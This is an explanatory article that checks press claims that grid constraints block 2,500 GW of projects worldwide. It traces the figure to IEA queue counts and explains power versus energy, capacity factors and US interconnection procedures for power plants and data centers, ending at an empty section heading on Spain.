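# McKinsey's claim that grid constraints are blocking 2,500 GW of power worldwide

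## What did McKinsey say, and what do its figures measure?

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, buildings full of computer servers that draw electricity day and night. Most data centers get that electricity from the public grid. The grid's operator must study and approve the connection before a new data center, power plant or large battery can join the grid. The connection queue is the list of projects that have asked to connect and are still waiting.

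On 22 October 2026 the press in Spain and Portugal reported a worldwide total for these queues of more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt, or one billion watts, is a rate of producing or using electricity, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one. The total came from *McKinsey Technology Trends Outlook 2026*, by Chui, Roberts and Catlin (2026), an annual report of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. The coverage also included a forecast that data centers could take 14% of US electricity by 2030. The 2,500 GW total adds together power plants, batteries and large consumers of electricity, including data centers. Some headlines wrongly described it as energy that is ready to use but blocked by the grid, as if AI could use it once the grid made room.

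### The claim and its headlines

The fullest press account appeared in the Portuguese business newspaper Jornal Económico, where Alves (2026), in *Redes elétricas tornam-se o principal travão à expansão da IA, alerta McKinsey*, gave these figures:

- More than 2,500 GW of energy projects, storage and large consumers are waiting for a grid connection around the world.
- US electricity demand from AI infrastructure should rise from about 30 GW in 2025 to more than 90 GW in 2030.
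- Over the same period data centers could come to represent 14% of total US electricity demand, against 3% in 2022.

These are translations from a press account, not McKinsey's English wording. McKinsey dates the report 15 September, five weeks before the Iberian coverage, but Alves says it was released on 22 October.

The Spanish online newspaper El Español ran the story early that morning under a stronger headline, in which the grid "bloquea" (blocks) 2,500 GW of energy (*La red eléctrica no avanza al ritmo de la IA*, 2026). Alves described the projects as "à espera" (waiting). A project can wait because the lines near it are full, because engineers have not reached its application yet, or because the developer lacks a permit or the money to build. "Blocks" attributes all of these delays to the grid. The headline also shortened "energy projects, storage and large consumers" to "energy",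 so readers of the headline could not know that part of the 2,500 GW would draw electricity from the grid.

El Español made a similar change to the 14% figure in the line under its headline, writing that AI data centers will absorb ("absorberán") that share of US electricity, without giving a year. Alves wrote about data centers in general, used "poderão" (could), and gave the figure for 2030. The switch to "AI data centers" matters because data centers also handle email, video streaming, bank records and most other business computing. Nearly all of the 3% in 2022 went to work of this kind, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

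Europa Press' *La red eléctrica no avanza al ritmo de la IA* (2026) appeared five hours after El Español's story, with exactly the same headline. Alves quotes a senior McKinsey partner, Benjamim Vieira, from a press release, and "blocks" may have come from a Spanish version of that release. If so, McKinsey or its press office chose the verb. Jornal Económico's headline also overstates what its article reports. It calls grids the "main brake" on the expansion of AI, but in the article McKinsey describes energy availability, grid access and the time it takes to secure a supply as emerging "structural constraints", without ranking them against other constraints such as chips or skilled staff.

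The wording has since spread beyond McKinsey. On 9 November, EcoPortal's *Un plan del FEM y Accenture fija 10 acciones urgentes* (2026) presented a plan from the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Accenture as a way to unblock 2,500 gigawatts of energy "stuck" ("estancados") in the world's grids.

### How McKinsey made the report

McKinsey advises companies, mostly large ones, and governments on strategy and management. The research it publishes also serves as an introduction to its services. The *Technology Trends Outlook* is for executives deciding which technologies deserve their attention. The 143-page 2026 edition covers 14 trends, including AI infrastructure, cybersecurity, quantum technologies and space. The previous edition covered 13 trends and used the same six measures of activity (Wright, 2025, *McKinsey*).

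Those six measures are search queries, news articles, patents, research publications, equity investment and job postings. For each trend, Chui and colleagues chose keywords, searched for them in a fixed set of databases (Google Trends for searches, Factiva for news, Google Patents for patents), removed false matches, and converted the counts into scores between zero and one. The scores are relative to the other thirteen trends and have no unit. Patents and research are combined into an "innovation" score, and news and searches into an "interest" score. The McKinsey team acknowledges that a publicity campaign can inflate the interest score. A separate rating from one to five, based on interviews with experts, measures how widely companies have adopted each technology.

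Counting how often people search for a technology or patent it is a reasonable way to rank trends, but it cannot measure how many gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect to the grid, so the energy figures must come from other work. *Electricity 2026*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, also gives a figure of more than 2,500 GW in queues, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *IEA Says the Age of Electricity Has Arrived*. The 14% matches a scenario in McKinsey's *Global Energy Perspective 2025*, which Power Philippines' *McKinsey flags data center power surge amidst grid hardware bottlenecks* (2026) covered eight months before the Spanish headlines.

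One energy figure does come from the report's own method. Alves reports that energy and sustainability technologies attracted more than $194 billion in 2025, the most of any of the 14 trends. This is equity investment, meaning money that investors put into companies, including the price of mergers and buyouts. Chui and colleagues leave out corporate capital and operating spending, such as what a utility spends from its own budget on a new power line or what a technology company spends from its own cash on a data center. The $194 billion therefore doesn't measure spending on grids.

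Two of McKinsey's other energy publications are for industries with a financial stake in the forecasts. *Powering AI* is for the power sector and discusses the risk of building too much for data centers that never arrive. *Charging ahead* is for makers of electrical equipment and says that data centers could account for more than 20% of growth in electricity demand through 2030. The readers' financial stake is a reason to check where a figure comes from, but it isn't evidence that the figure is wrong, and an article about the risk of overbuilding does little to promote more construction.

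### Power and energy

Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from mixing up power and energy. Power is the rate at which energy is delivered, measured here in gigawatts (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time, just as distance is speed multiplied by time, and a country's electricity is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running for a whole year gives 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

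The conversion also works backwards. The IEA, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity use of the world's data centers at 485 TWh in 2025:

485 TWh ÷ 8.76 = about 55 GW

All the world's data centers, AI and otherwise, therefore drew about 55 GW on average. The 2,500 GW is about 45 times as large, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the gigawatts in a connection queue are maximum ratings of very different things, while the 55 GW is an average of actual use. The ratio therefore doesn't show that building the lines would give AI abundant power.

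### The parts of a grid

Power plants generate electricity, and a transformer next to the plant raises the voltage to reduce the energy that wires lose as heat. For a given amount of power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current, and since the heat loss in a wire grows with the square of the current, it falls to a hundredth. The transmission grid then carries the power across a region or a country through high-voltage lines on tall steel towers. Near towns, other transformers lower the voltage again, and the distribution grid takes the electricity to homes and most businesses through smaller lines and underground cables.

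Substations are where lines meet and voltages change. They hold the transformers, and switches that can cut off a faulty line before the fault spreads. A house connects to the distribution grid, but a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt) usually needs a direct link to the transmission grid and its own substation, so one new customer can set off years of construction. Traditionally, the connection also marked a legal and financial boundary. The World Economic Forum's *AI data centres are generating their own power* (2026) describes it as the point where the customer's responsibility ended and the utility's began.

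A system operator runs a transmission grid and decides what can connect to it safely. Grids themselves store very little electricity, so the operator must keep generation matched to demand from second to second, while keeping every line within its capacity. The operator is Red Eléctrica in Spain and REN in Portugal. The United States has several, including PJM in the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, and ERCOT in most of Texas. Before a large project can connect, the operator studies how it would change the flows on surrounding lines, including when one of those lines has failed. If a line would be overloaded, either the grid must be reinforced or the project must change.

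Projects wait in a queue for these studies and for the construction that follows them. Americans call it the interconnection queue. Many operators keep separate lists for generators and for large loads, which are very large consumers that need their own grid study. Each entry is a request, and its size in gigawatts is the most power the project would ever send into the grid or take from it.

### From maximum ratings to real use

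Hardly anything on a grid runs at its maximum all year. A power plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. US nuclear plants average about 90%, while a solar farm, which produces nothing at night and less in winter, averages perhaps 25%. A gigawatt of nuclear therefore generates about 7.9 TWh in a year and a gigawatt of solar about 2.2 TWh. Both count as 1 GW in a queue.

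The equivalent measure for consumers is the load factor, which is average demand as a share of maximum demand. Oil refineries, which hardly ever stop, have load factors of 65 to 70%, and data centers tend to be steadier. With a load factor of 85%, a data center with a maximum demand of 1 GW would use about 7.4 TWh a year. Producing that much would take about 3.4 GW of solar panels, which would deliver most of it around midday and none at night.

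Alves describes McKinsey's 30 GW as demand from AI infrastructure in the US in 2025, without specifying whether it is a maximum or an average. It looks very much like the maximum demand of all US data centers, including those that don't run AI. An earlier McKinsey forecast, *AI's power binge*, had all US data centers using 224 TWh in 2025. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of 25.6 GW, which gives a load factor of 85% if the maximum is 30 GW. The figures could fit by coincidence, since they come from different publications. But if this reading is right, the label "AI infrastructure" is too narrow, and the rise to 90 GW describes data centers as a whole.

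Estimated electricity use in 2030 depends heavily on whether the figure is a maximum or an average. If US data centers drew 90 GW on average, they would use 788 TWh that year. If 90 GW is their maximum and the load factor stays at 85%, they would use 670 TWh. The 118 TWh difference is more than half of what McKinsey expected all US data centers to use in 2025.

The article's comparison with California has the same weakness. Alves writes that 90 GW is comparable to the state's current electricity consumption, but consumption is normally an amount of energy over a year, and 90 GW is a rate. The comparison might be with California's highest demand, its average use, or the combined capacity of its power plants. These figures differ, so whether the comparison holds depends on which one is meant.

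The unit of the 14% is clearer, because a share of a country's electricity demand is ordinarily a share of the energy used over a year. It already accounts for the hours when servers run below their maximum. It can't be compared with the 2,500 GW, because it is a forecast of how much electricity data centers in one country will use, while the 2,500 GW is a worldwide total of requests.

The 2,500 GW cannot be converted into an amount of electricity supplied without knowing how it divides among power plants, data centers and batteries. A power plant's rating is the most it could generate, while a data center's is the most it could consume. A battery's rating is the rate at which it can charge or discharge, often for only a few hours at a stretch, and over a year it returns less electricity than it takes in. A gigawatt of each adds 3 GW to the queue, but only the power plant provides new electricity.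 The total is a sensible measure of how much work is waiting for grid planners, since each of the three needs a study and perhaps a new line.

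## Where does the figure of 2,500 GW come from?

The 2,500 GW figure most likely comes from the IEA, which published the same total for the same three kinds of project seven months before McKinsey's report. Based on the IEA's separate figures for renewable power plants and batteries, renewables make up about two thirds of the total and batteries about a quarter. The rest, perhaps 200 GW, is large loads such as data centers.

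### The likely source

The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), an annual study of the world's electricity systems, reports in its executive summary that more than 2,500 GW of projects "remain stalled in grid connection queues worldwide." It lists three kinds of project: renewables, storage, and large loads such as data centers. The IEA's press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, gives the same figure and the same three kinds, so both would have been easy to find for anyone preparing a report on technology trends.

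McKinsey's total, as Alves reports it, matches the IEA's in size and makeup. The simpler explanation is that McKinsey borrowed the figure, since producing it independently would have meant collecting queue data from system operators around the world. The wording did change from "renewables" to "energy projects", a broader term that could also cover gas and nuclear plants, which the IEA does not name.

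One other possible source is the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable energy, which used a similar figure in May 2026. ESS News' *IRENA proposes global electrification target of 35% by 2035* (2026) reports the figure as up to 2.5 terawatts, or 2,500 GW, of solar, storage and wind projects. This fits McKinsey's wording less well, because it leaves out large consumers and is a maximum, while McKinsey and the IEA both give a minimum. IRENA may also have based its figure on the IEA's count, which was three months old by then.

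The IEA's own wording may help explain the Spanish headlines. Its report calls the projects "stalled" and elsewhere "stuck", and both words suggest that something is holding them back. The IEA advocates energy policies to its member governments, and it uses the 2,500 GW figure to argue that the world's annual spending on grids should rise by about 50% by 2030. This helps explain why it chose "stalled" over "waiting", though it doesn't make the count wrong.

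### What the total contains

The breakdown appeared in the trade press within days of the report's release on 6 February. According to Batteries International's *Grid connection queues 'chokepoint for BESS' says IEA* (2026), the IEA counted at least 1,700 GW of renewable projects in advanced stages and more than 600 GW of battery projects in connection queues as of 2025. An advanced-stage project is one that has passed early steps such as studies or permits. Neither figure includes large loads, so subtraction gives an estimate for those:

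2,500 GW − 1,700 GW − 600 GW = about 200 GW

This 200 GW is an inference, not an IEA figure. All three numbers are rounded minimums ("more than", "at least"). If the IEA rounded each one down to the nearest hundred, the true remainder could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 300 GW. The subtraction also assumes the three figures come from one consistent count. At most, it suggests that large loads are a small part of the total, probably around a tenth and possibly much less.

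Data centers are only part of that remainder. The IEA gives them as an example of a large load, a term that can also cover steelworks, chemical plants and factories that make hydrogen with electricity.

Even a rough breakdown allows an estimate of how much electricity the renewable projects could generate. Many queued projects are never built, so the full 1,700 GW of renewables in the count will not come into service. If it did, it would generate about 425 GW on average over a year, assuming the 25% capacity factor of a typical solar farm. Wind farms usually have a higher capacity factor, so the true average would depend on the mix.

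The batteries would not generate electricity; they would only store it. Most of the world's new batteries can discharge at full power for around two hours, according to IEA data reported in *COP31 Battery Storage Crisis* (Kizhakedath, 2026). At that duration, 600 GW of batteries would hold about 1,200 gigawatt-hours when full, enough to run the world's existing data centers for 22 hours at their average draw of 55 GW.

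On the demand side, 200 GW of large loads with a load factor of 85% would draw about 170 GW on average. The queue therefore seems to hold considerably more new supply than new demand, even after allowing for the hours when solar panels produce nothing. But these are worldwide totals, and a local grid can still be short of power, because a solar farm waiting in southern Spain does not help a data center waiting in Virginia.

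### How much of the backlog is due to AI

If large loads are around a tenth of the total, and data centers only part of that, then most of the 2,500 GW consists of projects with no direct connection to AI. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, an IEA study of the world's grids had already found 1,500 GW of renewable projects in advanced stages waiting to connect. A project usually needs years to reach an advanced stage, so developers must have started most of these before the rush to build data centers for AI.

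In its press release for that study, *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*, the IEA explained that grids were failing to keep pace with solar, wind, electric cars and heat pumps. The release doesn't mention data centers. Developers can build a solar farm in a fraction of the time a grid company needs to build a transmission line, so applications pile up wherever solar and wind grow quickly, with or without AI.

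Most of the growth in electricity use also comes from sources other than data centers. In *Electricity 2026*, the IEA forecasts that world demand will rise by 3.6% a year through 2030, with nearly 80% of the additional consumption in emerging economies and close to half of it in China alone. It attributes the growth to industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning as well as data centers. In the United States, however, it attributes around half of the growth in demand to data centers, so a claim about AI and the grid can be fair for parts of the US but misleading for the world as a whole.

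This argument needs two qualifications. First, data centers can add to the queue indirectly, because a developer who expects them to need electricity has a motive to propose a power plant or a battery nearby. Some of the supply waiting in the US is probably there for that reason, although the IEA's figures can't show how much. Second, 200 GW is small only relative to the queue. The average draw of 170 GW estimated above is about three times what all the world's data centers use today. If half of those large loads were data centers, and all of those were built, they would more than double data centers' electricity use worldwide.

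### How the IEA counts

The most important choice in the IEA's count is which project stages to include. The IEA's chart *Renewable energy and utility-scale battery capacity in advanced stages* (2026) covers projects "waiting in connection queues globally" in 2025, divided by stage. "Utility-scale" excludes the small batteries that households and shops install, and "advanced stages" excludes projects whose developers have done little more than apply. The chart also excludes large loads.

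It is less clear whether the same restriction applies to the full 2,500 GW, since the sentence containing that figure refers simply to "projects", but national figures suggest that it does. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, counted more than 2,060 GW of generation and storage in the American queues at the end of 2025, according to Nelder (2026) in *TT#14*. If the IEA had included projects at every stage, the United States alone would account for over 80% of the world total, leaving about 440 GW for all other countries combined and all large loads. Yet German grid operators received requests for about 400 GW of batteries in 2024 alone, according to Batteries International.

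Batteries make up about 750 GW of the American total, which is more than the 600 GW of batteries that the IEA reports for the whole world. Both figures can be right only if the IEA left out a large part of the American queue, probably the early-stage projects.

National figures also don't add up to a world total because they measure different things. Germany's 400 GW covers the 9,710 connection requests that arrived during one year, whereas a connection queue is made up of the projects waiting on a given date. Some of the German applicants will since have withdrawn or been refused, and some may have filed several requests for a single battery in the hope that one would succeed. The German figure also covers connections from medium voltage upwards, which includes part of the distribution grid, while other countries may publish figures only for projects that connect to the transmission grid.

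Countries also differ in the kinds of plant they count. Around 1,310 GW of the American total is generation. Solar and wind make up 76% of that, or about 1,000 GW, and other kinds of plant make up the remaining 310 GW or so. Any gas or nuclear plants in that remainder are part of the American queue, but they fall outside the three kinds of project that the IEA names. A worldwide queue that included them would be larger than the IEA's.

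Hybrid projects, which combine a solar or wind farm with batteries behind one connection, can be counted in two ways. Take a site with 200 megawatts of solar panels, a 100-megawatt battery and a connection that can carry 200 megawatts. One operator may record the 300 megawatts of equipment, while another may record the 200 megawatts that the grid can receive. As hybrids become more common, this choice can change a national total substantially even if developers' plans stay the same.

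Country coverage matters most for China, which builds more solar and wind than any other country. Kizhakedath reports that it added about 430 GW of the two in 2025. *Grid bottlenecks keeping 1700GW of renewables 'in the queue'* (Ross, 2025) gives 750 GW as the new renewable capacity expected worldwide that year, a figure announced at an IEA press conference. At that rate, the 1,700 GW in the queue would take a little over two years to build. But if the queue contains few or no Chinese projects, it should be compared with the roughly 320 GW built elsewhere, and would take more than five years. The second estimate suggests a much more serious blockage than the first, but neither is reliable without knowing how much of China is in the count.

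### The estimates from 2023 to 2026

The IEA's headline figure rose by about two thirds, from 1,500 GW in October 2023 to more than 2,500 GW in February 2026, mostly because the agency added new kinds of project. The 2023 figure covered only renewables in advanced stages. In October 2025, at the press conference that Ross covered, the agency's executive director, Fatih Birol, put the renewables in the queue at 1,700 GW. Four months later, *Electricity 2026* gave the same figure for renewables but added batteries and large loads to the total. On a like-for-like basis, the renewable queue grew by about 13% between 2023 and 2025.

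Construction grew much faster over the same period. According to the IEA, the 1,500 GW reported in 2023 was five times the solar and wind capacity added worldwide the year before, which implies additions of about 300 GW. By 2025, expected annual additions for all renewables were 750 GW. The later figure also includes hydropower and other sources, but solar and wind make up most of it. The world built renewables at a record pace despite the queue, although much of that building was in China and the grid may well have slowed it elsewhere.

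A larger number appeared in November 2026, three weeks after the Iberian coverage of McKinsey. It comes from *Renewables 2026*, the IEA's annual renewable energy forecast, and press accounts of it disagree. EcoPortal's *La AIE advierte un salto del 60 % en los proyectos renovables* (2026) reports 60% growth in the queues, entirely from batteries and hybrid projects, but gives no total in gigawatts. Kizhakedath reports growth from about 3,500 GW to nearly 4,400 GW, a rise of 26%, with batteries above 1,500 GW and hybrids at 600 GW. A 60% rise to 4,400 GW would have had to start from 2,750 GW.

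| Date | Account | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IEA | 1,500 GW | Renewables in advanced stages |
| October 2025 | Ross, from Birol | 1,700 GW | Renewables |
| February 2026 | IEA | More than 2,500 GW | Renewables, storage and large loads |
| November 2026 | Kizhakedath, from *Renewables 2026* | Nearly 4,400 GW | Renewables, batteries and hybrids |

Both articles give almost the same forecast for new renewable capacity through 2031 (4,770 GW in one, 4,800 GW in the other), so they seem to describe the same report. Either one article is mistaken or the two percentages refer to different parts of the queue. Kizhakedath's figures need some caution in any case. One of the IEA links in Kizhakedath's article, though not the one to *Renewables 2026*, carries a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies, so at least part of the research probably involved a chatbot.

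Part of Kizhakedath's account does fit the earlier data. The battery queue reportedly grew by about 900 GW in a year to more than 1,500 GW, which puts it at about 600 GW a year earlier, the same as in *Electricity 2026*. On these figures, everything else, including hybrids, stayed level at about 2,900 GW, which is consistent with EcoPortal's statement that batteries and hybrids account for all of the growth. Developers also withdrew about 160 GW of early-stage solar projects from the American queues after recent reforms there, so new applications may have continued outside batteries even though the total there did not grow.

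The remaining 2,900 GW is harder to reconcile with February's figures. *Electricity 2026* gave 1,700 GW of renewables for 2025, and no queue of renewable projects grows by 1,200 GW in a few months while construction continues. The likeliest explanation is a wider definition that includes early-stage projects. The mention of early-stage solar leaving the American queues supports this, since a count limited to advanced stages would not have included those projects. But it would be odd for the IEA to widen the definition for renewables but not for batteries, so an error in the reporting remains possible.

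The new total does not replace the 2,500 GW because it leaves out large loads, the only part of McKinsey's figure that directly includes data centers, and appears to include renewable projects at earlier stages. Most of the 76% increase over nine months probably comes from this change in what the IEA counted rather than from growth in the backlog, though the growth in batteries looks real.

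## What happens to a project in a connection queue?

A project joins the queue when its developer applies for a connection, and it leaves when it starts operating or the developer gives up. In the United States, a proposed power plant first undergoes engineering studies. Its developer then receives a bill for grid upgrades and signs a contract, and construction follows. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that plants that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to complete this process. That figure excludes data centers, which follow a separate procedure run mostly by local utilities.

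### From application to first power

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200-megawatt (MW) solar farm in the United States. In most of the country, the developer must follow the grid connection rules of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. FERC rewrote those rules in July 2023 in Order 2023. The main exception is Texas, where the grid operator, ERCOT, has its own procedure.

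*FERC Implements Generator Interconnection Process Reforms*, a law firm summary by English, Farrell and colleagues (2023), explains how developers apply. The grid operator opens a 45-day application window at least once a year. The developer names the point where the solar farm would connect and pays a deposit toward the studies, which is $250,000 for a project of this size. The developer must also prove site control, which means owning the land, leasing it, or holding an option to buy or lease it. The proof must cover 90% of the site at first and all of it before the final study. A further deposit of twice the study costs helps discourage speculative requests for projects that developers may never build.

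After 60 days of meetings with the applicants, the operator has 150 days for the system impact study. Engineers add the solar farm to a computer model of the grid and look for problems. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, divides the study into analyses of power flow, short circuits and stability. The Texas rules, ERCOT's *Generator Interconnection or Modification* (2026), require much the same tests.

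The power flow analysis calculates the current in every line and the voltage at every substation with the solar farm at full output. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and can fail if it touches a tree. Voltage has to stay within a few percent of its intended level to protect equipment, and a solar farm at the end of a long line tends to push it up.

Engineers then repeat the calculation with one element missing each time, such as a line or a transformer, because the grid has to keep working if any single one fails. Under this rule, called N-1, a line that looks half empty may have no room for more power. If two parallel lines can carry 500 MW each and one fails, its power shifts to the other, so together they can safely carry only 500 MW, not 1,000 MW.

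The short-circuit analysis covers faults, such as those caused by lightning, in which current surges toward the fault from surrounding generators. Circuit breakers must interrupt that surge. A new plant adds to it, so the study may show that even substations some distance away need stronger breakers.

The stability analysis simulates the first seconds after a fault. Conventional plants have spinning generators that must stay in step with one another. Solar farms connect through electronics instead, and FERC explains that engineers must program those electronics to keep the plant connected during a disturbance. If many solar farms disconnect at once, the sudden loss of output can turn a small fault into a blackout.

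When a test reveals a problem, the operator identifies an upgrade that would fix it and estimates the cost. The developers whose projects make the upgrade necessary have to pay for it, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Generation Interconnection Rule* explains. In the facilities study that follows, engineers design the equipment and refine the cost estimate. They have 90 days to produce an estimate within 20% of the final cost, or 180 days for one within 10%.

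The developer and the operator or utility then sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that fixes the operating terms and each side's costs. The developer builds the solar farm while the grid company builds the substation and any upgrades. Before energization, when the plant first connects to the live grid, engineers check its protective equipment. They then test the plant at rising output until it can begin commercial operation.

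The deadlines from the opening of the window to the end of a 90-day facilities study add up to 345 days, a little over eleven months. If a withdrawal forces the operator to repeat the impact study, another 150 days bring the total to more than sixteen months.

### How one withdrawal changes the other bills

A small example shows why withdrawals cause so much trouble. Call the 200 MW solar farm project C. The line it needs has 250 MW of spare capacity, after allowing for the failure of one grid element. Two 100 MW solar farms, A and B, applied earlier, and the full output of all three would flow over this line. The line has room for A and B, but C brings the total to 400 MW. Connecting all three therefore requires a $30 million upgrade, which would raise the spare capacity to 550 MW.

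Before Order 2023, the standard method was to study projects one by one in the order they applied. A and B would pay nothing, and C would pay the full $30 million. If a fourth project, D, then applied for 100 MW, it would also pay nothing, because all four would fit on the upgraded line.

If C's developer sees the bill and withdraws, the upgrade drops out of the plan. A, B and D need 300 MW, which is still too much for the old line, so D now triggers the upgrade and owes $30 million, though it has only half of C's capacity. Engineers have to restudy D to find this out, and they may have to restudy the projects behind it as well. D's developer may then withdraw too, leaving the next project in line to pay. English and colleagues call such withdrawals "cascading" and describe the resulting restudies as a major cause of delay.

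The old method worked when operators received a modest number of applications each year, many of them for large conventional plants. By 2022 it could not keep up with the number of applications. Operators completed 2,179 studies that year, 68% of them late, according to FERC.

FERC therefore ordered operators to study projects in clusters, meaning that all the projects from one application window go into the same study. The operator divides the cost of each upgrade according to how much each project contributes to the need for it. In the example the projects affect a single line in proportion to their size, so the shares follow their megawatts:

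| Projects in the cluster | A pays (100 MW) | B pays (100 MW) | C pays (200 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| B and C, after A leaves | – | $10 million | $20 million |
| A and B, after C leaves | Nothing | Nothing | – |

If A leaves, B and C still need 300 MW, so the upgrade is still required and their bills rise by a third. If C leaves, A and B fit on the existing line and no upgrade is needed. Clusters spread the cost of an upgrade among developers, but each developer's bill now depends on whether the others stay, and a withdrawal can still force a restudy.

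FERC added withdrawal penalties that rise with each stage to encourage developers to leave early or not apply at all. A developer who leaves during the facilities study can owe 10% of the upgrade costs assigned to the project. If A left then, it could owe $750,000, and its $7.5 million in upgrade costs would shift to B and C.

The penalties have an exemption that could let a cascade start again. A developer can withdraw without a penalty if the estimated upgrade cost rises by more than 25% from one cluster study to the next. The bills of B and C rose by 33%, so both could use the exemption. Without it, though, developers would risk a penalty for refusing a bill they could not have foreseen. A federal appeals court upheld the penalties and the exemption thresholds on 31 July 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

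PJM, the grid operator in the mid-Atlantic states, won approval for its own version of clusters before Order 2023. Its impact study has three phases, and developers can leave between them. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives the results for its first cluster. The number of projects fell from 306 in the first phase to 216 in the second and 130 in the third, mostly because developers withdrew. The impact studies in the three phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days. The cluster reached the agreement stage in December 2025, 23 months after the first phase began.

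PJM expects future projects to get their agreements in one to two years, and the first cluster took just under two. But the projects in that cluster had been waiting long before the studies began. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the applications covered by PJM's transition date from April 2018 to September 2021, so even the most recent applicants had waited more than four years by December 2025.

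American queues are now only partly first come, first served. Projects in the same cluster have equal standing, but earlier clusters still come before later ones, and the standard procedure doesn't give priority to projects the grid needs more. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, still describes the queues as first come, first served, and complains that valuable projects get stuck behind less important ones.

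### How long projects wait

Waits have more than doubled since 2008. *Queued Up*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual queue study (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), puts the typical time from application to operation at 22 months for plants finished in 2008, 36 months for those finished in 2015 and 55 months for those finished in 2024. According to a July 2026 summary by the American Public Power Association, the next edition found that the median had passed five years in 2025, including well over three years to reach a connection agreement.

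The median wait fell from 5.5 years for plants finished in 2025 to 4.8 years for those that started operating in the first half of 2026, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, the company that helps the laboratory collect its data. It is too early to credit Order 2023 with the drop, because a plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years in the queue applied in 2021, two years before the order.

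A change in the rules affects withdrawals sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Interconnection.fyi takes this as a sign that the order is working. That seems plausible, because a project that leaves early disrupts fewer studies.

Some future reductions in recorded waiting times may not reflect faster connections. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022, and it later told developers who had applied under the old procedure in 2022 and 2023 to apply again by 27 April 2026. Developers of 353 projects totaling 43 GW didn't reapply and lost their places. If databases measure the other projects' waits from the second application, they will leave out three or four years.

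A large part of the wait comes after the studies. For plants finished in 2024, the median time from agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 11 months in 2007. Rand and colleagues had the necessary dates for only about a quarter of completed plants. They point to causes largely outside the connection procedure, such as permits and contracts to sell the electricity, as well as to unfinished transmission lines. At the end of 2025, more than a quarter of the American queue (536 GW) already had a draft or signed agreement. These projects count as waiting for a connection even when the developer isn't ready.

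The wait also depends on a project's size and location. Projects below 20 MW follow a simpler procedure and typically reach an agreement in 12 to 18 months, while larger ones need about 30. In Texas, requests since 2010 have taken an average of 23 months. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, connects new plants without first requiring upgrades to the wider network, then orders them to cut their output, which is called curtailment, when the lines are full. Developers in other regions can ask for a lower grade of service that uses whatever capacity is available, but that alone doesn't seem to save much time, because these requests took 35 months on average, almost the same as requests for full service.

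### How a data center gets connected

A developer planning a 300 MW data center in PJM's territory applies to the local utility or the company that owns the transmission lines, not to PJM. Large loads have no equivalent of Order 2023. FERC had historically declined to regulate their connections, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, and state regulators oversee most retail electricity service. Application forms, studies and payments therefore differ between utilities.

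In PJM's territory, the owner of the lines runs its own study and plans the local equipment the data center needs. PJM then applies what FERC calls a "do no harm" test, which checks only that the new equipment won't make the wider grid less reliable.

Engineers use the same kind of computer model as for the solar farm, but check whether the grid can deliver 300 MW when other customers' demand is also at its peak. Low voltage becomes a bigger concern than high voltage. Engineers must also consider faults, when a dip in voltage may cause the data center's equipment to switch to backup batteries. The grid then suddenly loses hundreds of megawatts of demand, which can be as disruptive as losing a power plant.

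The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the system operator for much of the central United States, has gone further than PJM in writing rules for such customers. For most loads of 50 MW or more, it can require three extra studies, and it demands equipment that lets the grid company disconnect the load remotely. It normally limits changes in demand to 20 MW per minute, so a 300 MW data center would take 15 minutes to go from zero to full power.

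Unlike the solar farm, a large load also needs enough power plants to supply it. In June 2026 FERC gave PJM 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads.

The payments for studies are tiny compared with the billions of dollars a large data center costs. SPP charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the data center needs a detailed simulation of very fast electrical disturbances. The owner of the local lines can ask for $25,000 more. The maximum total, $335,000, is close to the solar farm's $250,000 study deposit.

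The rules on paying for upgrades differ much more. The solar developer pays for a share of the upgrades its project makes necessary. In PJM, the cost of local upgrades for a new load goes into the transmission charges for the surrounding area, so the data center pays along with everyone else there. If the data center never opens, or uses less power than expected, the other customers cover the difference.

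Buckeye, a PJM customer worried about such costs, told FERC that data centers had driven most of the roughly 10 GW of load growth in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, and that this growth had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that utilities have started asking developers for more money so that the utilities aren't left with the cost of an abandoned project.

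The division of authority may be changing. In June 2026 FERC issued separate orders about large loads to six regional operators, instead of the single national rule many had expected. Its order to PJM found that PJM's existing rules appear unjust and unreasonable, partly because they contain no specific application or study procedure for large loads.

Waits for data centers are harder to measure than waits for power plants, because the Berkeley Lab data cover only generation and storage. Burke says companies typically ask for power within two years, and she predicts that 50 to 60% of data center projects will be late. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that some may wait years for full service, or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

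### How Spain does it

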